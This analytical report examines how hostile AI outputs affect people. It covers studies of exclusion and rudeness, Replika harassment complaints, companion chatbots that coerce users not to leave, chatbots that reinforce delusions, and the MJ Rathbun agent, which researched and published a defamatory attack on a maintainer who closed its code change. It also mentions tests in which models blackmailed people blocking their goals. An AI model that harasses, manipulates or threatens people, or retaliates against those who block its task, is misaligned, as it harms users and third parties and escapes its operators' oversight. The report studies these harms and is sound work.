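These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Cyberball researchers ask people about their needs and mood, which can suffer whoever is responsible. In Ludlage's results, anger depended more on the source. This may be because people usually direct anger at someone they hold responsible, as Strawson's account of resentment would suggest. The participant who disliked Pepper's insults but did not blame the robot fits this pattern.

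Behaviour is an unreliable guide to how much a machine's hostility hurts. People accept more unfair offers from computers than from other people, but Jauch, Rudert and Greifeneder (2022) report in *Social pain by non-social agents* that exclusion provokes people to punish even a computer. Knowing that a machine has no feelings can also make retaliation easier. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of the 24 participants took a generally negative view of people being rude to rude robots, but 12 found it at least somewhat understandable, and one of the reasons given was that robots have no feelings. A user who swears back at a chatbot may therefore be deeply hurt, or may just know that the chatbot has no feelings to hurt.

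Another possible explanation is that the source matters more as time passes. Williams divides reactions to exclusion into an immediate, reflexive stage and a later, reflective one, in which people consider who excluded them and why. If he is right, exclusion by a machine should hurt as much as exclusion by a person at first, but the hurt should fade faster once the victim remembers that no one meant it.

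The meta-analysis gives little support to the idea that the first reaction is a reflex. Hartgerink and colleagues looked at 52 studies that varied some circumstance of the game, such as which group the other players belonged to. These circumstances should have made little difference to a reflex, but they changed the effect of exclusion on the first reaction by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. They made a smaller and less certain difference to the last measure (0.20). Studies with striking results may have been more likely to be published, which would exaggerate the first figure. Even so, people seem to take the situation into account to some extent from the start.

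The hurt appears to fade. The gap between excluded and included players narrowed from 1.36 standard deviations on the first measure to 0.73 on the last, taken about five minutes after the game on average. Hartgerink and colleagues usually had to estimate that time by allowing six seconds per question. The last measure was also often of a different kind from the first, so the narrowing may reflect a change in what the researchers measured as well as recovery.

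Some effects last longer. In a 2006 study, people with high social anxiety still felt the effects of a short game 45 minutes later. Reddy's fear lasted more than a day. None of the experiments described here that compared machines with people followed participants into the next day, so they cannot show whether knowing that the source is a machine helps people recover.

### Explicit threats

None of these experiments included a threat, and apparently no published experiment tests how people react to an explicit threat from a source they know is a machine. Ludlage's instructions to the language model ruled out threats, slurs and hateful content. The exclusion, rudeness and disappointing offers in these studies had ended by the time the researchers measured their effects. A threat adds the prospect of further harm, so it could cause fear that none of these studies would capture.

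The closest case is another of Banks's invented conversations. An AI decides that a worker is behind schedule and blocks non-work activities on their computer for 48 hours. When the worker protests, it promises further restrictions if they try to override it. This meets Schiller's definition of a threat, because the AI states a condition and says it will bring about the harm. It also appears able to do so. Twenty-one of the 28 participants judged the AI's behaviour to be bad. They mostly objected to the AI dominating the worker or taking control it should not have, and the threatening tone was one complaint among several. As with the demoralising reply, no one actually received the threat.

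Research ethics partly explain the gap. The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids psychologists from deceiving participants about research reasonably expected to cause severe emotional distress. Testing a credible threat would usually require such deception, because participants would have to believe that a machine might really harm them. Researchers also cannot ethically recreate months of hostility. Hartgerink and colleagues make the same point about long-term exclusion, which leads to helplessness and depression in Williams's final stage, resignation.

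Ethics review allows brief, mild unpleasantness. An ethics committee approved the experiment by Erel and colleagues. They debriefed their participants at length, invited them to try the friendlier versions of the game and checked that they left feeling positive. Ludlage's study did not need formal approval under Leiden University's checklist, although it was designed to irritate people and misled half of them about who they were talking to.

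An ethics committee might also approve an experiment with an empty threat. Researchers could tell healthy adults that they would be talking to a chatbot that might become hostile but had no access to anything outside the chat, and let them stop at any time. One group could receive a threat, a second an equally harsh insult and a third a neutral refusal. Asking about fear and anger immediately and the next day would show whether a threat that people know to be empty still frightens them, and for how long. But the warning would remove most of the surprise, so the results would probably underestimate how such a message affects someone who, like Reddy, has no warning and expects only help with homework.

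## What users report, and who is most at risk

Some users of commercial chatbots have described being insulted, threatened and sexually harassed by them. Much of this evidence concerns Replika, an app from Luka that lets people create a virtual friend, mentor or romantic partner. The reports show how some people react to hostile output outside a laboratory, but they don't reliably show how often it occurs, because users chose whether to report it.

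### Complaints about Replika

For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika from Google's app store, written between 2017 and 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews, kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative, and used a language model to identify 1,040 apparent complaints of sexual harassment. They then checked these, rejected 240 as mistakes and analysed the other 800.

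The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all reviews collected, but the share of users who experienced harassment could be higher or lower. Most people never review an app, and people who have an unpleasant experience may be more likely to write a review. The model probably missed some complaints, and the length limit of 68 tokens, or roughly 50 words, may have removed the most detailed accounts.

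In about 22% of the complaints, users said that the chatbot persisted after they objected, and 13% mentioned unwanted photos or requests for photos. In 12%, the chatbot started a romantic or sexual conversation and then asked the user to pay to continue. Another 11% described safety measures that failed, such as telling the chatbot to stop or choosing "brother" as the type of relationship. Nearly 40% were too vague to classify further.

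Complaints peaked at about 3% of reviews in December 2022, when Replika introduced erotic selfies for male avatars. They fell after Luka restricted sexual features early the next year. This suggests that many of the complaints resulted from product decisions rather than rare accidents like the one that may explain Gemini's message to Reddy.

Some reviewers thought real people were behind the messages. One believed staff were typing the replies, and another worried about privacy after the chatbot claimed to have recorded a video of them. This resembles Morewedge's finding that people attribute bad offers to humans. But Namvarpour and colleagues analysed only complaints, so we don't know from their study whether satisfied users had the same suspicion.

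One reviewer reported panic attacks and sleepless nights after the chatbot said it was going to chase them. Unlike Gemini's message, this was a threat in Schiller's sense, and the reviewer felt unsafe because of what the chatbot said it would do. The reviewer does not explain how they thought an app could chase them.

The paper concludes that harassment does no less emotional harm when the harasser is not human. The reviews cannot support that, because the researchers had no comparable group of people harassed by humans. Ludlage's results suggest that rudeness, at least, hurts somewhat less when people think it comes from a chatbot.

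### Screenshots, surveys and coercive goodbyes

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users had posted on Reddit, mostly as screenshots, and classified 29.3% as containing harmful behaviour by Replika. That figure counts factual errors as harmful, such as calling the French Open a golf tournament, and an AI model classified most of the excerpts. When people coded a random sample of 2,000, they found harm in only 22.7%.

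Verbal abuse appeared in 658 excerpts, or 1.9% of the total. Replika called users worthless or a failure, and one user swore back. Other users felt watched because Replika seemed to know about their clothes or daily routines. But people tend to post conversations that are funny, touching or shocking, and some users provoked the hostility. In one popular challenge, users gave Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do.

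Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, surveyed 283 people who had experienced mental health problems and said that a chatbot had affected them badly. About half of the 290 incidents they described interfered with daily activities. The effects lasted a few days in 34% of cases, a few weeks in 28%, and up to a year or more in 8%. This is some of the only evidence on duration, and it suggests that Reddy's day or more of fear was not unusually long. But the incidents ranged from rude replies to unhelpful advice, so the figures may not apply to hostile output alone. The survey also can't show how common such experiences are, because it included only people who had had one.

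An experiment avoids some of these selection problems. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first tested how six companion apps responded when a simulated user said goodbye. In 37% of farewells to five of the apps, the chatbot tried to manipulate the user into staying. The sixth, a wellness app, never did. In about 5% of farewells to the same five apps, the chatbot acted as though it could physically stop the user or forbid them to leave.

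The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot described grabbing some of them by the arm and told them they were not going. These users sent an average of 1.6 more messages, compared with 0.2 after an ordinary farewell. Of the about 50 people in this group who wrote back, a third reacted negatively, and one asked "Are you threatening me?" But 44% were polite, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening.

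These replies are better evidence that people can be polite to machines than anything in the failed replications, though some participants may have been playing along. The percentages exclude everyone who left, who may have been the most disturbed or the least bothered. Anger partly explained why people kept writing, but the researchers did not ask about fear.

### Personal history and loneliness

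One participant in that experiment wrote on Reddit that the chatbot's farewell reminded them of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left, and of another who had hit them. A reader without that history might have found the same message merely odd.

Chandra and colleagues describe 15 kinds of circumstance that affect how users experience a chatbot's behaviour, including past trauma, current mood and a lack of social connections. They give the example of two composite characters, John and Leah, who both receive harmful suggestions. John, who is restless but coping, loses trust in the chatbot. Leah, who is already struggling with her body image, comes to physical harm after it advises her to "regain discipline". Everyone in the survey reported a bad experience, so the results can suggest which circumstances matter but not how much each one raises the risk.

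Loneliness might raise the risk by making people quicker to see a mind in a machine. Banks and Li cite research suggesting that people with few social connections are more motivated to anthropomorphise, but they also cite studies that found little or no direct link between lacking social contact and using AI companions. In their own experiment, people who thought AI could plan and act tended to see more potential in it as a companion, but only if they had a strong sense of purpose in life, which does not fit the stereotype of a lonely user who sees a friend in any chatbot.

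This research concerns companionship and does not establish whether lonely people are more hurt by hostile messages. But unlike Reddy, lonely people may be alone when they read one.

### Children

Young children seem more likely than adults to see a mind in a machine. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) describes a study of 18 families with a Google Home speaker. The children were more likely than the adults to see the speaker as a family member and to think it had thoughts and feelings. Those aged five to seven became emotionally attached to it. A child who believes a speaker has feelings might well believe it could be angry with them, but the study did not test this.

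There is very little direct evidence on hostile output. Of the 800 complaints about Replika, 21 came from people who said they were minors. They expressed disgust more often than fear. That may be because of the messages' sexual content, or because a child has to be fairly old and confident to write a review. The youngest children, who are perhaps the most likely to believe a threat, would not appear in such data.

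Lawsuits have drawn attention to teenagers. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose app offers chatbots with different personalities, alleging that the company was responsible for her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. Zhang and colleagues cite the case because the boy had formed a romantic relationship with a chatbot, not because it had threatened him.

### Long companion relationships

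People in long relationships with a chatbot have more to lose if it becomes hostile. When Luka removed erotic content from Replika in 2023, some users' companions began rejecting suggestions they had previously welcomed, and called them gross. According to Guingrich and Graziano, many users felt the chatbot's personality had changed, and for some it was like a real break-up. This is fairly close to evidence about hostile output, but it is hard to tell how much of the distress came from the insults and how much from losing the relationship. Another user felt betrayed when Replika claimed to have had sex with someone else, though this claim was neither an insult nor a threat.

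De Freitas and colleagues found no difference in how people responded to manipulation after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. But they tested only a message that aroused curiosity by hinting that the chatbot had more to say, and a ten-minute difference is a poor proxy for months of companionship.

Familiarity could also protect people. Someone who has seen a companion forget their name or contradict itself might take its insults less seriously. Heyselaar's theory that social responses to a technology fade with familiarity would predict this. A year-long study of new users could compare their early and late reactions to hostile messages.

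### Paranoia and delusions

A hostile message could be especially harmful to someone who already fears persecution, because it may look like proof. Suppose a chatbot writes "I am watching you", and the recipient considers this ten times as likely if someone is watching them as if nobody is. By Bayes' rule, the message multiplies the odds that someone is watching by ten. A person who began with a one-in-a-million suspicion would now put the chance at about one in 100,000 and could safely dismiss it, while a person who began at 20% would now put it at about 71%. Delusions do not follow this calculation, and they often resist contrary evidence, but a message that is harmless to one recipient could plausibly terrify another.

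This remains a hypothesis. One participant in the survey by Chandra and colleagues felt watched or stalked because a chatbot seemed to have their personal information, but the paper does not report that they had paranoid symptoms. Another participant asked a chatbot about noises they had heard at home. The reply was not hostile, but it suggested a link between the noises and their past schizophrenia, which distressed them and made them distrust their own senses.

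Most of the delusion cases reported in 2025 and 2026 involve chatbots that were too agreeable. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) uses the popular name for such cases and describes psychologists' efforts to secure safeguards for vulnerable users. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that delusions can develop when chatbots affirm or encourage grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. Harrison Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026) covers an analysis of delusional users' conversations, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced the users' beliefs.

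*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then turned to it for personal advice. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market well enough to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. He contacted several politicians before entering a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving the ward, he had no symptoms and was working full-time. One case cannot show that ChatGPT caused his illness, but its replies clearly did not help.

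The man also had delusions of reference, meaning he took unrelated events or messages to be about him. This is an extreme version of one half of perceived intent, the impression that a message is meant for its recipient. It suggests how such a person might read "You and only you", the phrase that unsettled Reddy. But a chatbot could do as much damage by gently agreeing that someone was following the person as by claiming to follow them itself, and a search for threatening language would find only the claim.

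### When seeing a mind goes with benefit

Even if hostile messages hurt more when people see a mind behind them, users may not be better off seeing none. Guingrich and Graziano found some evidence for this. In early 2023 they surveyed 82 Replika users, recruited through Reddit, and 135 non-users. Users rated how Replika had affected their social interactions, relationships with family and friends, and self-esteem. Non-users guessed how it would affect theirs. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a measure of social benefit and compared it with how human, conscious, capable of feeling (experience) and capable of acting (agency) people thought Replika was.

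| Perceived quality | Correlation with benefit, users | Correlation with expected benefit, non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Human likeness | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Consciousness | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Experience | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Agency | 0.32 | 0.32 |

People who saw more of a mind in Replika reported more benefit. With so few users, the true correlation between perceived consciousness and benefit could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. It is unclear which causes which. Seeing a mind might make a chatbot's support more valuable, or people who badly need support might be more inclined to see a mind. People who enjoy using Replika may also simply rate it highly on everything.

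The survey took place within weeks of the peak in harassment complaints about Replika, yet hardly any respondents reported harm. People who felt harassed had probably deleted the app, or had little reason to spend time on a forum for its users. The survey therefore shows only that perceiving a mind was associated with benefit among people who had kept using the app.

It also asked about the relationship as a whole, which was warm for most of these users. Perceiving a mind in a chatbot may strengthen the effect of whatever it writes, making kind messages more helpful and cruel ones more hurtful. Qin and colleagues' results fit the second part of this idea, since reactions to an AI's mistakes were closer to reactions to a human's among people who thought AI could feel. To test both parts, researchers could measure how conscious people think a chatbot is, then randomly give them a kind or a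 cruel reply. If the idea is right, people who think the chatbot is more conscious should feel better after the kind reply and worse after the cruel one than people who think it is less conscious.

Assessors should therefore be wary of treating the perception of a mind as a harm in itself. Persuading users that a chatbot has no mind might soften an insult, but it could also take away comfort that some of them value. One surveyed user said caring for their Replika had probably twice prevented them from committing suicide.

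### Averages and rare harms

A product can raise its users' average wellbeing while seriously harming some of them. Suppose a companion app raises the wellbeing of 990 out of every 1,000 users by one point and lowers that of the other ten by 50 points. Average wellbeing rises by about half a point, so a study that reported only the average would make the app look mildly beneficial.

Small studies may not include any of the people who are seriously harmed. None of the 82 Replika users surveyed said the app had been very harmful to their social lives. Even if they had been a random sample of users, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Replika had more than ten million registered users by October 2024. If it seriously harmed just one in 10,000 of them, that would be a thousand people, and a survey of 82 users would almost certainly include none of them.

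Larger experiments would be of limited help, because ethics committees would exclude many of the people at greatest risk. Case reports and complaints can identify rare harms, but they do not show how many people used the same chatbot without trouble. To estimate how often harm occurs, researchers would need to know how many people received a certain kind of message and what happened to them afterwards. Companies have the data on messages, and hospitals have some of the data on outcomes.

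A company also cannot rely on protecting only the users it already knows to be vulnerable. Østergaard's patient had no personal or family history of mental illness, and he started using ChatGPT as a student who wanted help with his thesis.

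## When a machine's threat is also dangerous

Most of the hostile output described so far could hurt people only through their reactions to it. A companion app that writes that it will chase someone cannot do so. But some AI systems can now act outside a conversation, and some people use AI to make threats they mean. Assessing these cases involves judging both what the source can do and how its words affect the recipient.

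### Making a threat and posing one

Professional threat assessors distinguish making a threat from posing one. In a study for the US Secret Service in the 1990s, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or come close to it. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand, and most people who send such threats never attack anyone. (Threats from a current or former partner are a stronger warning sign.)

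Assessors therefore look beyond alarming words and ask whether the person has the means to carry out the threat and access to the target, how specific the threat is, whether the person persists, and what their motive is. A threat is credible if its source, or someone behind it, has the means to carry it out and might do so.

These questions have very different answers for a chatbot confined to a conversation and for an agent with web access, accounts and memory.

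| | Confined chatbot | Agent with web access, accounts and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Words shown to one user | Publishing posts, sending email and using any other tool the operator has connected |
| Specific detail | What the user has typed or the service has stored | Anything it can find online about the target's work, family and past |
| Access to the target | Ends when the user closes the chat | Can reach the target's colleagues, employer and readers, even if the target has never used it |
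| Persistence | Lasts as long as the user stays | Can continue for days, using notes on what it has already done |
| Motive | Usually no aim beyond the next reply | Has a task that someone may be blocking |

Detail and persistence are harder to interpret in an agent than in a person. Someone who spends days digging through a stranger's past has shown they care enough to do that, and may care enough to do something worse. An agent can do the same research in minutes and may keep running until someone stops it, so an assessor can infer less from its effort about what it will do next. But the research still makes the agent more capable of harm, because an attack that includes some true personal details is more believable.

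Assessors can consider motive without deciding whether an agent wants anything. In the blackmail tests, models acted against the people who were in the way of a goal. In practice, it may be enough to know what goal the operator gave the agent and who is in the way.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, charting software that programmers download around 130 million times a month. Maintainers review code changes that other people propose. Coding agents had flooded the project with poor submissions, so its policy required a human who understood the code to be involved in every new submission.

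In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change that would make matplotlib slightly faster. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it working on their computer. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself and written it up as an exercise for beginners, although making the change himself would have been quicker. He closed the agent's request.

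The agent then published a 1,100-word post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh reproduces parts of it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the wider web for personal information, and it presented invented details as fact. It accused him of prejudice and claimed he had rejected its code out of insecurity, to protect "his little fiefdom". On the closed request, it linked to the post and commented, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent later posted an apology, but the first post stayed online.

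Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post and that watching agents get angry was "funny, almost endearing", but also that "the appropriate emotional response is terror". He was not afraid of violence because, as he explained in a later post on The Shamblog, he already knew that the rant came from an agent and not from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him. By contrast, the technical explanation people gave Sumedha Reddy had not reassured her.

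Shambaugh feared what such agents could do. He imagined an employer asking ChatGPT to review his job application and the chatbot finding the post. He wondered how many people would pay if an agent connected their anonymous accounts and threatened to expose an affair. His fear seems to have depended more on capability than on perceived intent, though he did consider intent when he described the possibility of software that "independently chose to attack the human standing in its way".

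He was also unusually well prepared. He had used coding agents, had removed his personal information from data brokers' records, and had time to write a rebuttal the same day. Someone who knew less about agents might well have believed a stranger had become fixated on them.

### Reputational harm

The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. His estimate is informal and covers only people who chose to comment, so it is weak evidence about readers in general.

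The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations Shambaugh had never written. This was the second time within days that false statements about him from an AI system had become public. He suspects that someone asked an AI tool to extract quotes from his blog, which blocks such tools, and that the tool made them up. The site retracted the article and, in an editor's note quoted in PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, admitted to "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool".

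Shambaugh thinks his rebuttal has worked for now, and he does not report losing work or friends. The harm he could show was limited to false claims under his name, strangers who believed them and the time he spent correcting them. That harm is real, and none of it depended on what the agent intended. Readers who believed the post thought less of him because of what it said, whether it was written by a spiteful person, an agent following orders or an unsupervised agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists Shambaugh among those harmed, though it gives the agent's operator as unknown.

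### How far the agent acted alone

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, they described MJ Rathbun as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, manage its own schedule and blog about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

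The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. (One line of the statement says "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests a "not" is missing.) When the agent reported a bad reaction to the post, the operator replied only that it "should act more professional". The operator did not explain why they left the agent running for six more days.

The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, not to let humans or AI intimidate it, and not to "be an asshole". Shambaugh found the file remarkably ordinary. It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

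Some people doubted that the agent had acted alone. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that someone could also easily tell one to do it. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent.

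His best evidence is the agent's activity log. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. It also produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have. This makes it very likely that software wrote and uploaded the post, but the log would look the same if the operator had started the attack with a single message. Only the operator's own account rules that out, and the operator has an obvious reason to play down their part.

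Even if no one ordered the attack, the operator may have made it more likely. OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared. Shambaugh could not tell whether the operator had made the agent combative or it had gradually become so.

He argues that whether a person ordered the attack matters less than many people think, because either people now have an easy, untraceable way to harass others, or software can start harassing people unprompted. He is right about the harm, but the distinction matters for prevention. Requiring an agent to get approval before publishing would stop an attack that nobody ordered, but it wouldn't stop an operator who wanted one.

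Some accounts of the case obscured the operator's role. *The Scott Shambaugh Situation Clarifies How Dumb We Are Acting* (2026), a blog post by a software developer, objects to a Wall Street Journal article that described the bot as apologising. It proposes a headline saying that a software engineer responsible for bullying through irresponsible use of AI had not yet apologised. The criticism holds under all of Shambaugh's scenarios, which differ only in how much a person is to blame. That person either wrote the attack, directed it, or gave an agent the means to publish it and told the agent not to ask first.

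It is hard to say how common such attacks are. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that published complaints about the volunteers who had blocked it. Matias (2026), who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked on social media in November whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. He expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common.

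### Threats that people make with AI

When a person uses AI to make a threat, there is a human intention to assess. AI can make the threat more frightening, the person more able to carry it out, or both.

The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports a surge of abuse in 2025 against Caitlin Roper and her colleagues at the Australian campaign group Collective Shout, while she was campaigning against violent video games. Hundreds of the posts were aimed at her. An extract from the same article in Hsu (2025), *Generative AI-powered threats and harassment are becoming more traumatising*, mentions a picture of her hanging from a noose and another of her on fire. Some videos showed her in a blue floral dress that she owns. Roper had worked in internet activism for years, but she said details like the dress made the threats feel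 more real.

Roper had worn the dress in a newspaper photograph, and an image generator could have copied it from there, so the dress doesn't show that anyone had been near her wardrobe. But some of the harassers also claimed to have used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to work out how to find the women at home and in local cafes. If that is true, AI also made the women easier to reach, which is a stronger reason to fear an attack than any picture.

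By making personal details easy to add, AI also makes it harder to tell which threats are dangerous. Suppose that one in 100 people who send death threats would act on them, and that 60% of those who would act include personal details, compared with 6% of the rest. A detailed threat then has about a 9% chance of coming from someone who would act. If AI raises the 6% to 30%, that chance falls to about 2%. There are as many dangerous people as before, but the police have more than four times as many detailed threats to check. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever a tool helps harmless senders add detail more than it helps dangerous ones.

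The police can also dismiss threats too quickly. In 2023 someone posted a three-minute TikTok video aimed at Jennifer Johnson, a judge in Florida, in which an animated man attacks a woman with a hatchet and shoots her. According to The 19th's *‘Not a way to live’* (2025), the full video named Johnson and talked about her divorce, children, and where she lived and worked. When she reported it, she was told that "it's usually the ones that bark, don't bite".

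Fein and Vossekuil found roughly that, but their finding is about threats in general, and this one showed that its maker knew where to find her. Johnson said that law enforcement took five months to take it seriously. A court eventually gave the man who made it the maximum sentence of 15 years. The tool he used has little bearing on how dangerous he was, and accounts of it differ. The 19th attributes the video to AI, while The Star's article says that he most likely used a character tool in the video game Grand Theft Auto 5.

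Some people who cannot carry out their threats are still dangerous because they can use them to extort victims. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (2025) warns about criminals who claim to have kidnapped someone's relative and send an altered photo as proof. They sometimes send it in a message that soon disappears, so that the family has little time to notice a missing tattoo or scar. The notice does not mention AI, but AI tools make such photos much easier to produce.

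Criminals can fake voices too. According to The Star, cloning a voice once took hours of recordings but now takes less than a minute of audio. In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a US Senate committee about a ransom call she had received. She heard what she took to be her daughter sobbing, and then a man demanded money. Her daughter was safe, and DeStefano believed the callers had cloned the daughter's voice.

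Criminals who fake a kidnapping have no hostage to hurt, but they can take a family's money. Assessors therefore need to judge capability separately for each kind of harm. The FBI advises people to try to contact the relative before considering payment and to agree on a family code word in advance. This should work because the family's fear, unlike Reddy's, rests on a false belief that a phone call can correct.

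Other criminals who lack the means to do harm use someone else's. In swatting, someone makes a false emergency call to send armed police to a target. The Star reports that one serial swatter used simulated gunfire to suggest a shooter was in the car park of a high school in Washington state. The school locked down for 20 minutes while police officers and federal agents responded.

### The speaker's state of mind

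To convict someone of making a true threat, American prosecutors have to prove something about the speaker's state of mind. The leading case is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a singer he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, but he kept opening new accounts. Some messages suggested he was watching her, and one read "Die. Don't need you." Whalen stopped walking alone and cancelled some of her performances.

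The Colorado courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must also show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the messages as threatening violence.

Justice Kagan's majority opinion says that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, so a statement can be a threat even without that state of mind. The Court requires the state of mind to keep people from censoring themselves for fear of being misread. Kagan's account of threats is closer to Schiller's than the definition in *Virginia v. Black* is, and it leaves room for a chatbot's message to be a threat even if the chatbot means nothing by it.

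When a model produces a threat, there may be nobody to convict. To apply the recklessness test to the model, a court would have to decide whether a model can consciously disregard a risk, which philosophers have not settled. The test is also meant to keep people from silencing themselves for fear of prison. A model has no such fear, although its developer might make it refuse harmless requests for fear of being sued.

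Prosecutors would probably look for a person instead. A user who asks a chatbot to write a threat and then sends it is an easy case. An operator is a harder case, because the recklessness test depends on what they realised. Someone who tells an agent to deal with people by itself and never reads its messages may not know that it is threatening anyone. The test could therefore favour operators who supervise their agents less closely, at least until someone complains to them.

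MJ Rathbun's post did not threaten violence, so the agent's operator would be safe from a charge of making a true threat in any case. Shambaugh calls the post defamatory. In the United States, a private person who sues for defamation usually has to show only that the publisher was negligent, and letting an agent publish attacks on named people without reading them first might count as negligence. Shambaugh could still lose if a court considered him a public figure in this dispute or treated the claims about his insecurity as opinion.

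According to The 19th, every US state has some kind of law against written or electronic threats to kill, but courts have handled AI-generated content inconsistently. They have struggled to determine who is liable and whether anyone had criminal intent.

In a recent Florida case, a person allegedly made a threat to a machine. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a local report that a woman in Bonita Springs told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the police. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she admitted using Claude like a "diary", apparently without realising that Anthropic staff could read it.

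A court can examine her state of mind, unlike Gemini's. Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that allows another person to see them, which could include a chat that a company monitors. But *Counterman* also requires some awareness that someone might feel threatened, and prosecutors may find that hard to show if she thought she was writing in a diary.

The Florida woman's words could be a sign of danger even if they were not a crime. Wilkins mentions the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, which the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan. OpenAI staff had known about the attacker's chats months earlier. A threat assessor would want to know whether the Florida woman had a gun and whether she had taken any steps towards an attack, neither of which depends on whether she meant anyone to read the chat.

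Threat law may therefore cover a message that frightened no one when its writer typed it, but it does not cover Gemini's message to Reddy.

### Perceived intent and actual capability

The table below classifies four AI outputs by how strongly they gave an impression of intent and how much harm their source could do beyond upsetting the recipient.

| | Little capability | Real capability |
|---|---|---|
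| **Strong impression of intent** | Gemini's message asking Reddy to die | MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh |
| **Little impression of intent** | ChatGPT's threat to scratch a car in the parking experiment | The invented quotations in Ars Technica |

The quotations attributed statements to Shambaugh that he never made, and they appeared on a major news site, but a search for hostile language would miss them because they attacked no one. An output can also become dangerous without a change in its wording. If Gemini had been able to send email from Reddy's account, the same paragraph would have been a reason to check what else it had sent.

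## Where harm taxonomies put machine-generated threats

A harm taxonomy sorts the harms an AI system can cause into categories. Companies use taxonomies to decide what to test for, and incident database maintainers use them to decide what to record. If an output fits no category, it may never be tested for or recorded.

In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and warned that the same word may describe different problems. There was also no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The main taxonomies sort harm by its cause, the content of the output, who is hurt or the kind of damage, and several combine these.

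An influential early taxonomy, published by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind in 2021, grouped the risks of language models into six areas and put threats under toxic language, alongside insults and profanity. A separate area, human-computer interaction, included the risk that people who see a chatbot as human-like may rely on it too much. Later taxonomies have largely kept hostile language separate from the perception of a mind, which they treat as a risk of misplaced trust. Neither category covers the possibility that an insult hurts more because the recipient perceives someone behind it.

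### Sorting by content

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, sorts harms mainly by content. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 categories: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, specialised advice and sexual content. MLCommons now uses 12 categories for both its safety and jailbreak tests.

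Gemini's message to Reddy violates this standard because it encourages suicide. The insults that came first don't violate it, because the hate category permits a chatbot to demean people "on any basis other than their sensitive personal characteristics", and Gemini called Reddy a burden without mentioning his race, religion or anything similar. The message would probably have passed if it had stopped just before "Please die".

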